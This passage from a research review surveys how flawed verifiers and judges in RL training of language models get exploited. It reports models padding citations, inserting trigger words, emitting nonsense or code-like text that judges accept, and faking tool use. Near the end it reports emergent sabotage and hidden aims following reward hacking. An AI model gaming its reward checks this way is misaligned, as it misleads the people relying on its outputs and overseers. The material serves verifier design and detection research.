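Egashira and colleagues gave two models sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added one kind of error at a time to an otherwise perfect verifier. Without these errors, the average reward rose from about 0.2 to 0.9.

| Planted error | What the model learned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random false accepts or rejects, at 20% or 50% | To add correctly, but more slowly | Delay |
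| Rejects correct answers in a common format | To use a different format | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in English | Qwen answered in Chinese, and OLMo fooled the language detector with repetitive words | Longer delay |
| Accepts answers that are close to the right one | To get close | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | To open with the word and mostly add correctly | Plateau |
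| Accepts any answer containing "python" | To write something like code and invent its output | Collapse |

The verifier that rejected English started with a false-reject rate of almost 100%, but it did less lasting damage than accepting wrong answers because of a single word. A model can avoid false rejects by finding a different kind of correct answer that the verifier accepts. Once it finds a false accept, it gets the full reward for a wrong answer, so training no longer pushes it to improve. In Gupta and Joshi's summary, final accuracy was 85.6% with clean verdicts, 64.3% when the word that triggered false accepts was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python".

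The two words led to different results because they appeared alongside different habits in the model's outputs. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage of the outputs that contain a given word or phrase, calculated from the true verdicts. In a group with two right and two wrong answers, a phrase that appears only in the wrong answers has a conditional advantage of −1, and a phrase that appears in one right and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of 0.

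Rewarding a phrase that was common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage made the model unlearn the task. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage died out before the model could exploit them. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau whether they started out common or rare, and the rare ones spread along with the correct answers.

A verifier's error rate doesn't always predict how well it will work in training. Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepts close answers and halved its tolerance range by accepting errors in only one direction. The new verifier made fewer false accepts at the start but led to worse results, apparently because the model learned to aim consistently too high or too low.

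Using a correct verifier at every tenth step mostly repaired the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required one at every second step. In most cases the model kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct answers.

These errors were planted in simple arithmetic, and results with real verifiers are mixed. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with LLM judges that predicted whether a program would pass them. Training with the 30-billion-parameter judge led to a final score of 0.869, close to the clean score of 0.884. With the 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge assigned kept rising. That looks like over-optimisation, but each judge had only one run, and the two judges differ in both how often they err and what kinds of errors they make.

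*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found much less harm from leaky tests when it compared the original unit tests for a set of programming tasks with stricter ones. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, and close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, but accuracy on new tasks barely changed. The models' typical wrong programs were the same before training, so the tests seem to have rewarded existing mistakes without giving the models an easy way to make more of them.

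Wrong reference answers fall somewhere in between. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that models trained on incorrect answers scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than models trained on clean ones. The incorrect answers came from the model's own mistakes, so the verifier rewarded the same mistake every time a question came up, whereas Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time. The title overstates the harm at low error rates, where Gupta and Joshi report an average loss of 1.5 points with 10% of the answers wrong.

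Real verifiers often accept many wrong answers. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measured the share of wrong answers that three verifiers caught. Public tests for programs caught 82–91%, constraint checks for logic puzzles caught 35–56%, and a model checking its own answers to olympiad problems caught 9–13%.

### A task with exactly measurable reasons

The verifiers in these experiments judge answers and programs. A citation reward also has to assess the reasons given for an answer, and normally their quality can't be measured exactly. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) found a task where a program can measure the quality of the reasons exactly.

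The model has to explain why a gate allowed or blocked an agent's tool call. Its "citations" are features of the call, such as the user's role or the target domain, and not documents. Ten features describe each call, and each feature has only a few possible values, so there are exactly 124,416 possible calls. This makes it practical to compute the right explanation in full:

1. A program runs the gate on every possible call and stores the decisions in a table.
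2. To test a set of features, it holds their values fixed and looks up every combination of the others. If the decision never changes, the set is sufficient to explain it.
3. It tests all 1,024 subsets of the ten features and keeps each sufficient set from which no feature can go. These are the minimal sufficient reasons.
4. It compares the features in the model's explanation with these reasons.

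Precision (P) is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal reason. Recall (R) is the share of a minimal reason's features that the explanation cites, using whichever reason it matches best. The true score is their F1, 2PR/(P + R), minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

Suppose the shop's gate blocks a refund because of three features: the tool is the refund tool, the purchase is more than 30 days old and the user is not a manager. An explanation that cites exactly these three scores 1. One that leaves out the user's role has a precision of 1 and a recall of ⅔, for a score of 0.8. One that cites all three along with five irrelevant features has a precision of ⅜ and a recall of 1, for a score of 0.55.

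The score is exact only if a good explanation is defined as one whose cited features account for the gate's decision. It doesn't show whether the model used those features to reach its answer.

### Selection error and optimism

Arunkumar and colleagues then built seven worse verifiers, each with one flaw that a developer might plausibly introduce:

- **Outcome-only** checks whether the explanation states the right decision and ignores the reasons.
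- **Sufficiency** scores how far the cited features determine the decision.
- **Recall-only** scores how much of a minimal reason the explanation covers.
- **Noise** misreads whether the explanation cites each feature, with a probability of 5%, 15% or 30%.
- **Coarse categories** cannot tell certain related features apart.
- **Stale policy** computes the reasons from a version of the gate with one rule missing.
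- **LLM judge** asks Claude Haiku, a small commercial model, which features the explanation cites, instead of using a fixed program.

Before training, they measured each flaw on explanations of known quality for 60 calls. Some explanations were accurate, and others were incomplete, padded, empty or wrong. For every pair of explanations with different true scores, they checked which one the flawed verifier preferred. Selection error is the probability that it prefers the worse one, with a tie counting as half. They also averaged the verifier's score minus the true score. A positive average means the verifier is optimistic, and a negative average means it is pessimistic.

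The sufficiency verifier gives a score of 1 to two of the three refund explanations, the precise one and the padded one. Suppose it gives 0.9 to the incomplete one.

| Pair | True scores | Verifier's scores | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise, incomplete | 1 and 0.8 | 1 and 0.9 | 0 |
| Precise, padded | 1 and 0.55 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 |
| Incomplete, padded | 0.8 and 0.55 | 0.9 and 1 | 1 |

The selection error is 1.5/3, or 0.5, and the verifier's scores are too high by an average of 0.18. On the full probe set, the selection error was 0.208.

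### Four kinds of result

Each training run started from the same version of Qwen3-4B, already fine-tuned on example explanations, and lasted 150 steps. The verifier under test set the rewards, while the exact program scored every rollout separately. The table shows the true score on 96 explanations for gates that training did not use. This score was 0.731 before training. Where a cell has two numbers, they come from two runs with different random seeds.

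| Verifier | Selection error | True score after training | Steps with no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Recall-only | 0.132 | 0.692 | 75 |
| Outcome-only | 0.504 | 0.714 | 137 |
| Noise, 5% | 0.043 | 0.821 | 0 |
| Noise, 15% | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0 |
| Noise, 30% | 0.308 | 0.641 | 0 |
| Coarse categories | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
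| Stale policy | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| LLM judge | 0.090 | 0.865 | 26 |

Training with the sufficiency verifier, which ignores irrelevant features, led the model to pad its explanations with them. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. On the first run's test explanations, the verifier's score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen to 0.667. The explanations got slightly shorter during training, so a check on length would have missed the padding. The recall-only verifier also ignores irrelevant features and had the same effect.

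Almost from the start, every rollout contained the right decision and earned the full reward from the outcome-only verifier, so 137 of the 150 training steps had no signal. The true score moved to 0.714, which is within the margin of error of its starting value.

With 5% noise, the model ended close to the runs with exact rewards. With higher noise, it ended between 0.641 and 0.678, no better than with the sufficiency verifier. Arunkumar and colleagues say that higher noise dilutes the signal, but this seems too mild, because a diluted signal would have left the model near 0.731. An earlier run with 15% noise fell to 0.083. They blame its training setup, which did not limit the size of each update, but that setup also used smaller groups and twice the learning rate.

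The remaining flaws did no clear harm, because they changed the scores without changing the ranking much. The best example is the stale policy, where the reported rewards were only 0.62 and 0.46 at the end of training. A developer watching them would have thought the runs were failing, but the true scores were among the best. The second run with coarse categories did somewhat worse than the researchers had predicted.

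Training with the LLM judge also did no measurable harm, with a true score of 0.865 against an average of 0.871 for exact rewards. This surprised the researchers because the judge had appeared optimistic on the model's first explanations, where its score was 0.884 and the true score was 0.731. On the probe explanations, it was slightly pessimistic and had a selection error of only 0.090, so the direction of a verifier's bias can depend on which outputs it evaluates. This was a single run, and the judge's task was easy, since it only had to list the features an explanation mentioned and a program did the scoring.

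### Are optimistic verifiers worse?

Arunkumar and colleagues summarise their results with a formula. Damage is the true score after training with exact rewards minus the true score after training with the flawed verifier. If s is the selection error and u is the share of steps with a signal, then

damage ≈ β × s × u

where β is 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. With a selection error of 0.2 and a signal in half of the steps, an optimistic verifier would cost about 0.18 and a pessimistic one 0.08. They recommend a pessimistic verifier if a developer has to choose.

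However, the optimistic and pessimistic verifiers also differed in the kind of error they made. The harmful optimistic verifiers had systematic flaws. The pessimistic runs appear to be the four with noise, the two with a stale policy and the one with the judge, and of these only the noise did real damage. The experiment doesn't include a systematic, pessimistic verifier that ranks outputs badly. Egashira and colleagues' results suggest that such verifiers are less dangerous, since systematic false rejects mostly delayed training. But pessimism still has a drawback, because a verifier that rejects everything in one area gives the model nothing to learn from there.

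The researchers fitted the formula after the original runs, then repeated the experiment with different software, a second model and several training setups. The sufficiency verifier damaged the model in all ten new runs, and in seven the damage was more than twice its standard error. It overstated the true score by 0.14 to 0.31 each time. Recall-only verification was worse again, and optimistic verifiers still did more damage per unit of selection error.

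The size of the damage did not replicate. The average damage from the sufficiency verifier was 0.218 in the original runs but only 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. Neither the number of trained parameters, the numerical precision nor longer training explained the difference. The ratio between optimistic and pessimistic damage was 3.2 (interval 1.0 to 10.5) in the new runs, compared with 2.3 in the original ones. In one of the new outcome-only runs, the damage was 0.094, as much as under the sufficiency verifier, so saturation can be harmful.

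The prediction that a more capable model would suffer more damage did hold. The sufficiency verifier did little damage (0.017) to the second model, Phi-3.5-mini, when it started with a score of 0.672. When better preparation raised the starting score to 0.764, the damage grew to 0.087. The more capable model seems to have been better at finding the verifier's flaw.

The padding also appeared in a further test on 14 public access-control policies. The padded explanations had the highest F1 of any model, at 0.779, although their precision was tied for the lowest. Real policies often have only a few features, so citing nearly all of them lowers the score only slightly. Even the exact score can be higher for padded explanations in some settings, which is a good reason to report precision separately.

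### From policy features to source citations

The closest equivalent of the sufficiency verifier is a citation reward based on whether the cited passages together support a claim. VeriCite's test and DR Tulu's reward both work this way, so a model could score higher by citing every page it had found. The repeated statutes in Hu and colleagues' experiment were similar padding.

But DR Tulu's citation precision rose during training, so padding isn't inevitable. The rubrics that supplied most of its reward may have discouraged padding, or the model may rarely have produced any.

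The warning about missing precision terms therefore applies to documents too, though the experiment's numbers probably don't. No program can list every minimal set of passages that supports a claim, so people must supply the true ranking, and they will sometimes disagree. Judging citations is also harder than the judging in this experiment, because it requires deciding whether a passage supports a claim, not just whether the reply mentions it.

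### How far do the studies agree?

Much of the disagreement comes from using the same percentage for different things. In Plesner and colleagues' main experiment, 15% noise reversed 15% of the groups. In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, it meant a 15% chance of misreading each of ten features, so about 80% of explanations contained at least one misreading. The results are therefore compatible, even though the noise was nearly harmless in the first experiment but not in the second.

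The studies broadly agree that moderate random errors slow learning and that the worst outcomes come from false accepts that the model can learn to cause. Whether random errors also lower the final result depends partly on how long training continues. In the wider literature, Gupta and Joshi also found that whether a model could exploit an error mattered more than how often the error occurred.

Arunkumar and colleagues also present selection error as an answer to Egashira and colleagues, who found that error rates don't predict what training will do. This works less well for a verifier that only passes or fails outputs. Take one good and one bad output. The verifier prefers the bad one if it makes both possible errors, which has probability ab if the errors are independent. It ties them if it makes exactly one, which has probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Counting ties as half gives

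selection error = ab + ½ × [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)] = (a + b)/2

For pass/fail rewards, selection error is the average of the false-accept and false-reject rates. The verifier with one-sided tolerance had fewer false accepts at the start than the two-sided one, and no false rejects. Its selection error was therefore lower, but it led to worse training. Selection error is more informative for graded rewards, where it can show that a padded explanation outranks an incomplete one.

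### Tests to run before training

A developer can still learn a lot from a probe set, which for the shop might contain a few dozen requests, each with a good reply and several worse ones. One worse reply could omit the deadline, another could cite every help page, and a third could apologise and do nothing. People rank the replies, then the developer runs the verifier on them and counts how often it scores a worse reply above a better one. Mu and colleagues tested their rule-based reward in much the same way.

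The verifier's particular mistakes matter more than its average error rate. If nearly all of them involve replies that cite every help page, the developer knows what training is likely to reinforce. But the developer can find only the flaws that somebody thought to include in the probe set. Arunkumar and colleagues found the padding problem in advance because they had written padded explanations.

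A short pilot run can reveal behaviour that nobody anticipated. It shows how often all the rollouts in a group get the same reward, which predicts saturation. Checking a sample of the outputs by hand also shows which habits the verifier rewards and whether those habits go with good answers, as in Egashira and colleagues' conditional advantage. Yu's replay of rollouts through a gate is a similar test for written policies.

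Verifier error rates measured before training can go out of date. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. They recommend measuring false accepts and false rejects separately, on the model's own outputs, at the start and end of training.

For verifiers made of code, a developer can generate the bad outputs automatically, a technique called fuzzing. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, takes correct outputs, alters them in known ways and runs them through both the verifier under test and a stricter one. Any output that the first accepts and the second rejects points to a possible bug. In one example, a deliberately weak verifier checked only whether a JSON tool call contained the required fields. Ray then made it stricter one check at a time:

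| Check added | Bad outputs accepted, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Required fields present | 437 |
| Correct tool name | 374 |
| Correct argument values | 187 |
| No extra fields | 124 |
| No duplicate fields | 62 |
| Nothing outside the JSON object | 0 |

Duplicate fields are easy to overlook. An invoice output could give the total twice, first as 240.50 and then as 204.50, and a parser usually keeps one without raising an error. If the verifier keeps the correct total and the accounting software keeps the other, the output earns the full reward even though it leads to a wrong payment.

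Ray also searched for exploits by trying outputs and keeping those that earned a reward. For JSON, the search succeeded within two tries in 98 of 100 trials. However, the outputs came from a prepared pool. If about 87% of them could fool the verifier, as in the main test, two random picks would succeed just as often. A model in training would first have to produce such an output by itself.

In tests of existing software, Math-Verify, a widely used answer checker, accepted all ten outputs that contained the right number but never marked a final answer. Whether that is a bug depends on what the developer wants to reward. The validator jsonschema rejected all 80 bad tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them, so the test didn't measure how well it enforces a schema.

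Ray warns that a stricter verifier can also reject good outputs. The JSON test couldn't detect this because all 500 of its outputs were bad, so a verifier that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. A test set for the shop should therefore include correct replies in unexpected forms, such as one that lists the JSON fields in a different order or gives the deadline as "two weeks from Thursday".

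## How do models exploit the checks?

A probe set can show which mistakes a verifier makes, but not which ones a model will learn to exploit. Researchers first measured this kind of exploitation carefully with learned reward models.

### Learned reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of people, because collecting human judgments on every output of a training run would cost too much. They treated the large model's scores as the true reward, trained smaller reward models on its comparisons between pairs of answers, and then optimised language models against the smaller reward models. The true reward rose and then fell, while the smaller reward model's score kept rising.

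Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting one. If a developer samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the true reward is

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. For reinforcement learning, the formula is R = d(α − β log d), which turns down more slowly. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the first formula peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking from a larger sample makes the result worse.

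Simple random errors can't explain the fall in true quality. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores one point higher is then half a point better on average, so choosing higher-scoring answers would still improve true quality. Gao and colleagues conclude that their reward models' errors must have been of a different kind, which fits the later finding that systematic errors do the most damage in training.

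GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't solve the problem. In these experiments, a KL penalty kept the model closer to its starting point, but the true reward at any given distance was no better. The penalty acted like stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

How far is too far? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, relate the answer to the amount of preference data. In their simplified model, the gain in true reward is at most

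σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the logarithm is 7.6, so a divergence above 7.6 can't raise this limit. Doubling the data raises the logarithm to 8.3 and the largest possible gain by only about 4%. The same general pattern fitted their experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for people.

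This limit comes from learning a reward from a sample of comparisons. A JSON parser doesn't have it, because the parser applies the same exact rule however much training has changed the model. But the parser can still reward bad outputs if its rule leaves something out. A rubric can fail in both ways, since the judge may misread a criterion and the list of criteria may be incomplete.

### A weak judge and a strong one

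Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two failures in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. Rewards came from a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, in some runs and a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. A panel of three stronger models scored the same responses with the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training.

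To measure exploitation, the researchers compared the model's responses every 25 training steps and listed the criteria that the training judge newly credited. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the judge newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the one with a weight of 3, the rate is 30%.

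| | Weak judge, medical | Weak judge, science | Strong judge, medical | Strong judge, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 75.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| False accepts, as a share of all verdicts | 10.3% | 19.8% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Exploitation rate during training | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% | 15–21%, no trend | 19–28%, no trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. With the strong judge, the two rose together. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in the same way as the smaller original model.

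The rising exploitation rate is harder to interpret than the gap between the two scores. A judge that gives inconsistent verdicts on similar responses will wrongly award some new credits at every check. Once the model stops improving, it earns fewer correct new credits, so the wrong ones make up a larger share even if their number hasn't grown.

The 53,447 wrong credits were of three kinds, in fairly equal numbers. For the headphones request, they might look like this:

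- **Partly met criteria (36%).** The rubric asks for the 30-day limit and the last day for a refund. The reply gives only the limit, and the judge passes it.
- **Unstated content (35%).** The rubric asks the reply to say that the refund goes to the customer's card. The reply says only that a refund is coming, and the judge infers the rest.
- **Loose matches (29%).** The rubric asks about opened headphones. The reply discusses returns in general.

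The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting multi-part criteria into separate ones should reduce the first kind of mistake, although the study doesn't test this. Using a better judge greatly reduced exploitation but didn't eliminate it.

A better judge costs more to run, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a cheap sign that training should stop. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, sampled ten responses per question, and calculated how probable the model would find the same responses without the rubric. The self-internalization gap is the average difference in log-probability per token:

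gap = log P(response, without the rubric) − log P(response, with the rubric)

As the model learns to do unprompted what the rubric asks for, the gap moves towards zero. In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped improving in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the training reward kept rising. The gap is therefore useful to a developer who can't afford a panel, though each setting had only one training run.

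### What the rubric leaves out

The gap measures only how well the model has learned the rubric it was given, so it can't reveal a bad rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts when it judged without the rubric.

Training improved the completeness of the answers by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 points, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

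The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight went to things that a response should contain, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% to checking that statements were true or that unwanted material was absent. Listing the facts that a good answer needs is much easier than listing every false or irrelevant statement that a bad one might add.

The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, and the judgments without a rubric may have their own bias. Conciseness fell far more than anything else, so the panel may partly have been reacting to length. The drop in factual correctness is more worrying, because a patient could act on a false claim.

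An outside benchmark also leaves the question open. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the model trained with the strong judge kept improving until the end, while the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. That supports using the strong judge, but about three-quarters of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics also goes to things an answer should include, so the benchmark could reward the same long answers.

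Mahmoud and colleagues suggest giving more weight to errors, adding criteria for specific faults and updating rubrics during training, but they don't test these changes. A better judge reduced the loss of quality but didn't remove it, so a developer could at least compare some answers without the rubric during a pilot run.

### Planted biases

It is hard to tell which of an ordinary judge's biases a model is exploiting, or when it began doing so. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added biases to the reward deliberately in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One judge scored each response against the rubric. Another checked for a single irrelevant feature and added 0.5 to the reward if it was present. The features were certain words, a blessing, praise of the response itself, and a particular layout.

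Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks and on medical questions, with one planted bias per run. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. It didn't learn to exploit the bias toward a blessing in the instruction tasks or the bias toward a certain layout in the medical questions, perhaps because it rarely produced either there.

The researchers counted exploitation as starting once the biased reward had moved away from the clean one and the feature was common in high-scoring responses. They compared this starting point with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. For example, if 30% of good responses and 20% of bad ones contain the feature, the odds ratio is (0.3/0.7)/(0.2/0.8), or about 1.7. A value below 1 means the feature is more common in bad responses.

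| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Medical | Words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each task, the model found a bias sooner if the feature tended to occur in good responses, because training was already reinforcing those responses. This finding comes from only six runs, but Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments also support it.

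The model scored lowest on HealthBench after training with the self-praise bias, even though it had found that bias last. It scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. After training with a planted bias, it scored 44.4 with the bias towards certain words, 43.2 with the blessing and 36.1 with self-praise.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for exploitation. It has access to the prompts, responses, scores and rubrics, but not the clean reward or the name of the bias. The agent compares early responses with late ones, identifies a possible shortcut, writes code to count it, and then narrows down the step at which the shortcut began to spread.

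The best version of the monitor found the exploitation in all six runs, and its estimates of when the exploitation began were off by an average of 20 steps. Most of that error came from the layout run, where the exploitation grew so gradually that its true starting point is debatable. A simpler monitor, which assessed each step separately, missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. Self-praise in a response may look normal unless the reader knows that the model didn't write that way earlier in training.

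The comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm, because all six runs contained exploitation. The agent doesn't repair anything, so a developer who gets a warning still has to fix the judge and return to an earlier version of the model. Acting early is worthwhile, because Shen found that a penalty only partly removed a violation the model had already learned.

### Searching for show

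A model that has to search before it answers can run a search and then ignore the results. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this tool-call hacking. The usual rewards check the format of the tool calls and the correctness of the final answer, so a model can pass both checks without using the search results.

In one demonstration, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a search result with the single word "content". DeepResearcher, an existing research agent, wrote that it had found the information and carried on. They report that this happened consistently, but they don't give a rate.

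They also retrained DeepResearcher with additional tools. It then made 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the browser that opens the pages. This is weaker evidence of exploitation, because the short extracts in search results may be enough to answer many questions.

Their remedy requires the agent to state, after each tool result, whether the result was helpful and, if so, to cite the passages it will use. A program checks that the citations are real and consistent with this verdict. During training, the program also alters some of the evidence and measures how the agent's verdict changes. Let q be the probability of the verdict "helpful" with the real result, and q′ the probability with the altered one.

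- If the agent called the result helpful, the program replaces the cited passages with unrelated text. The reward is q − q′.
- If the agent called it unhelpful, the program inserts a passage that looks relevant. The reward is q′ − q.

Suppose the shop's agent opens the refund page and gives "helpful" a probability of 0.9. The program then replaces the page with text about garden furniture. If the probability drops to 0.1, the agent gets a reward of 0.8. An agent that calls every result helpful would stay at 0.9 and get no reward.

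This test shows that the verdict depends on the page, but the answer may still come from memory. Because the replacement text is about a different topic, the agent only needs to recognise the topic to pass. It could identify the refund page and then promise 30 days when the page gives 14. Proof-of-Use separately rewards answers that the cited passages support, which should catch this error, but it gives that reward less weight as the agent gets more answers right. A stricter test would change the number on the page and check whether the answer changes too.

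Across seven sets of questions, an LLM judge accepted 67% of the trained Proof-of-Use agent's answers on average, compared with 60% for the retrained DeepResearcher. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Proof-of-Use agent first learned from examples written by GPT-5. But imitation alone doesn't explain the result, since a version trained only on those examples averaged 42%.

Further experiments suggest that the rewards themselves helped. Testing two steps per rollout instead of one made training more stable and improved the final result, while removing the reward for supported answers often made training collapse. In the demonstration with the word "content", the Proof-of-Use agent marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool. The paper does not measure how often the final answers depend on the evidence, which someone relying on the agent's citations would want to know.

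### Following the constraint instead of the request

Format instructions are easy to turn into rewards because a program can count words or look for a required phrase. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that most models had overfitted to the small set of such constraints in existing benchmarks. They introduced IFBench, which tests models on 58 new constraints. Models that did well on the familiar constraints often did much worse on these.

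Training on checkable constraints can also make a model put the constraint ahead of the request. Suppose a customer asks a model to explain the refund rules in exactly three sentences, using the word "receipt" twice. Any three sentences that together use the word twice will pass, even if they explain nothing. A stricter format check wouldn't help, because the format is already right.

Pyatkin and colleagues trained on a wider variety of constraints, which improved performance on new ones. They also combined the constraint check with a reward model's score for overall quality, to protect the rest of the answer. This reduces the incentive to ignore the request, but it reintroduces a learned reward that the model can over-optimise.

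Rewarding a model for form can make it worse at following instructions. Qwen3-4B scored 31.7 on IFBench before training and 33.3 after training without a planted bias. When training included a bonus for a particular layout, the model scored 27.3, although the clean judge still rewarded it for following instructions. A planted bias towards certain words also lowered the score to 27.3, and one towards self-praise lowered it to 23.7.

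A general test of quality may miss this kind of damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising model scored 10.5 and the model trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge shares some of the preferences the model had learned to exploit.

### Nonsense that passes

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found problems with using either programs or models to check mathematical answers. The programs compared each answer with a reference, and the answers they accepted were almost always correct. But they also rejected about 14% of correct answers, often because the answer was in an unexpected form. They rejected a larger share of correct answers from more capable models, whose answers were more varied.

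The researchers therefore had a small language model recheck every answer that the program rejected. This raised the trained model's average score on six mathematics tests from 55.0 to 57.3. When they fine-tuned the small model to verify answers more accurately and repeated the training, the best average was only 55.6.

After about 450 training steps, the model had found outputs that the fine-tuned verifier wrongly rewarded. Some were a single symbol, and others were long stretches of meaningless text. The training reward jumped, the true reward collapsed, and accuracy on the tests fell.

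Huang and colleagues tested which verifiers had this weakness by writing 13 kinds of fake answer for 471 problems. The table shows two of these kinds, along with each verifier's accuracy on real answers that the program had rejected.

| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Accepts empty symbols | Accepts answers with a misleading introduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before fine-tuning | 0.68 | 0.49 | 23.6% | 21.7% |
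| Same model after fine-tuning | 0.73 | 0.62 | 29.5% | 35.0% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Fine-tuning made the small verifier better at judging ordinary answers but worse at rejecting fakes, so anyone who tested it only on ordinary answers would have picked the wrong version. Even before fine-tuning, the verifier accepted more than a fifth of these fakes, yet the model being trained never exploited it. Huang and colleagues think the model wasn't capable enough to find the weakness. It may also have produced such outputs too rarely for training to reinforce them, in which case a different model, or the same one trained for longer, could still learn to exploit the verifier.

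xVerify gives its verdict directly, while the other two write out their reasoning first. The researchers argue that this reasoning gives a misleading answer more opportunity to steer the verdict. When they used xVerify-3B in training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of the true ones and accuracy kept rising.

That is good evidence for xVerify-3B, but weaker evidence for direct verdicts in general. Both direct verifiers in the comparison come from the same project, so their training data may explain their robustness. Some verifiers that reason first also did well. Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 1.2% of the fakes on average, although a mathematics-specialised version of similar size accepted 12%.

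Agents have exploited judges in a similar way. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta benchmark in which agents use the apps on a simulated phone. Its verifier compares every action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a reference list. A program checks exact details, such as which email the agent replied to, as well as the order and timing of the actions. An LLM judge compares free text, such as the content of a message.

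When the researchers used an early version of this verifier as a reward, the agent learned to exploit it in search tasks, where the only action to check is the final message to the user. The agent filled the message with increasingly complicated text that looked like program code. This text gave the user no information, but it led the judge to accept the message.

Froger and colleagues added a check on the style of the message. The check applies to every task and doesn't require the right answer. They report that it stopped the exploit in later experiments, but give no figures. The check is sensible and easy to run, but it targets a kind of text the researchers had already seen, so a different trick might still work.

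They also tested the verifier on correct sequences of actions that they had altered, sometimes in ways that should still pass and sometimes in ways that shouldn't. This is quick but, like a probe set, it finds only mistakes that somebody anticipated. They then compared the verifier with human labels on 450 real attempts by agents. It matched 98% of the labels, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were good. A single LLM judge with all the same criteria in its prompt matched only 72%, and just 53% of the attempts it accepted were good.

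The comparison strongly supports having a program check exact details and a judge check only the free text. It is weaker evidence of how well the verifier resists exploitation, because the 450 attempts came from agents doing the benchmark, and an agent in training may produce messages unlike any of theirs.

### Does exploiting one check lead to other misconduct?

A model that learns to fool a judge may learn a narrow trick, such as using a layout that earns a bonus. It could also learn that cheating is acceptable, which would affect its behavior far beyond the task.

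In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat. It also became more likely to sabotage research code, cooperate with malicious users and hide its aims, although training hadn't rewarded any of this. Ordinary safety training improved its behaviour in conversations, but some of the misconduct remained when it worked as an agent.

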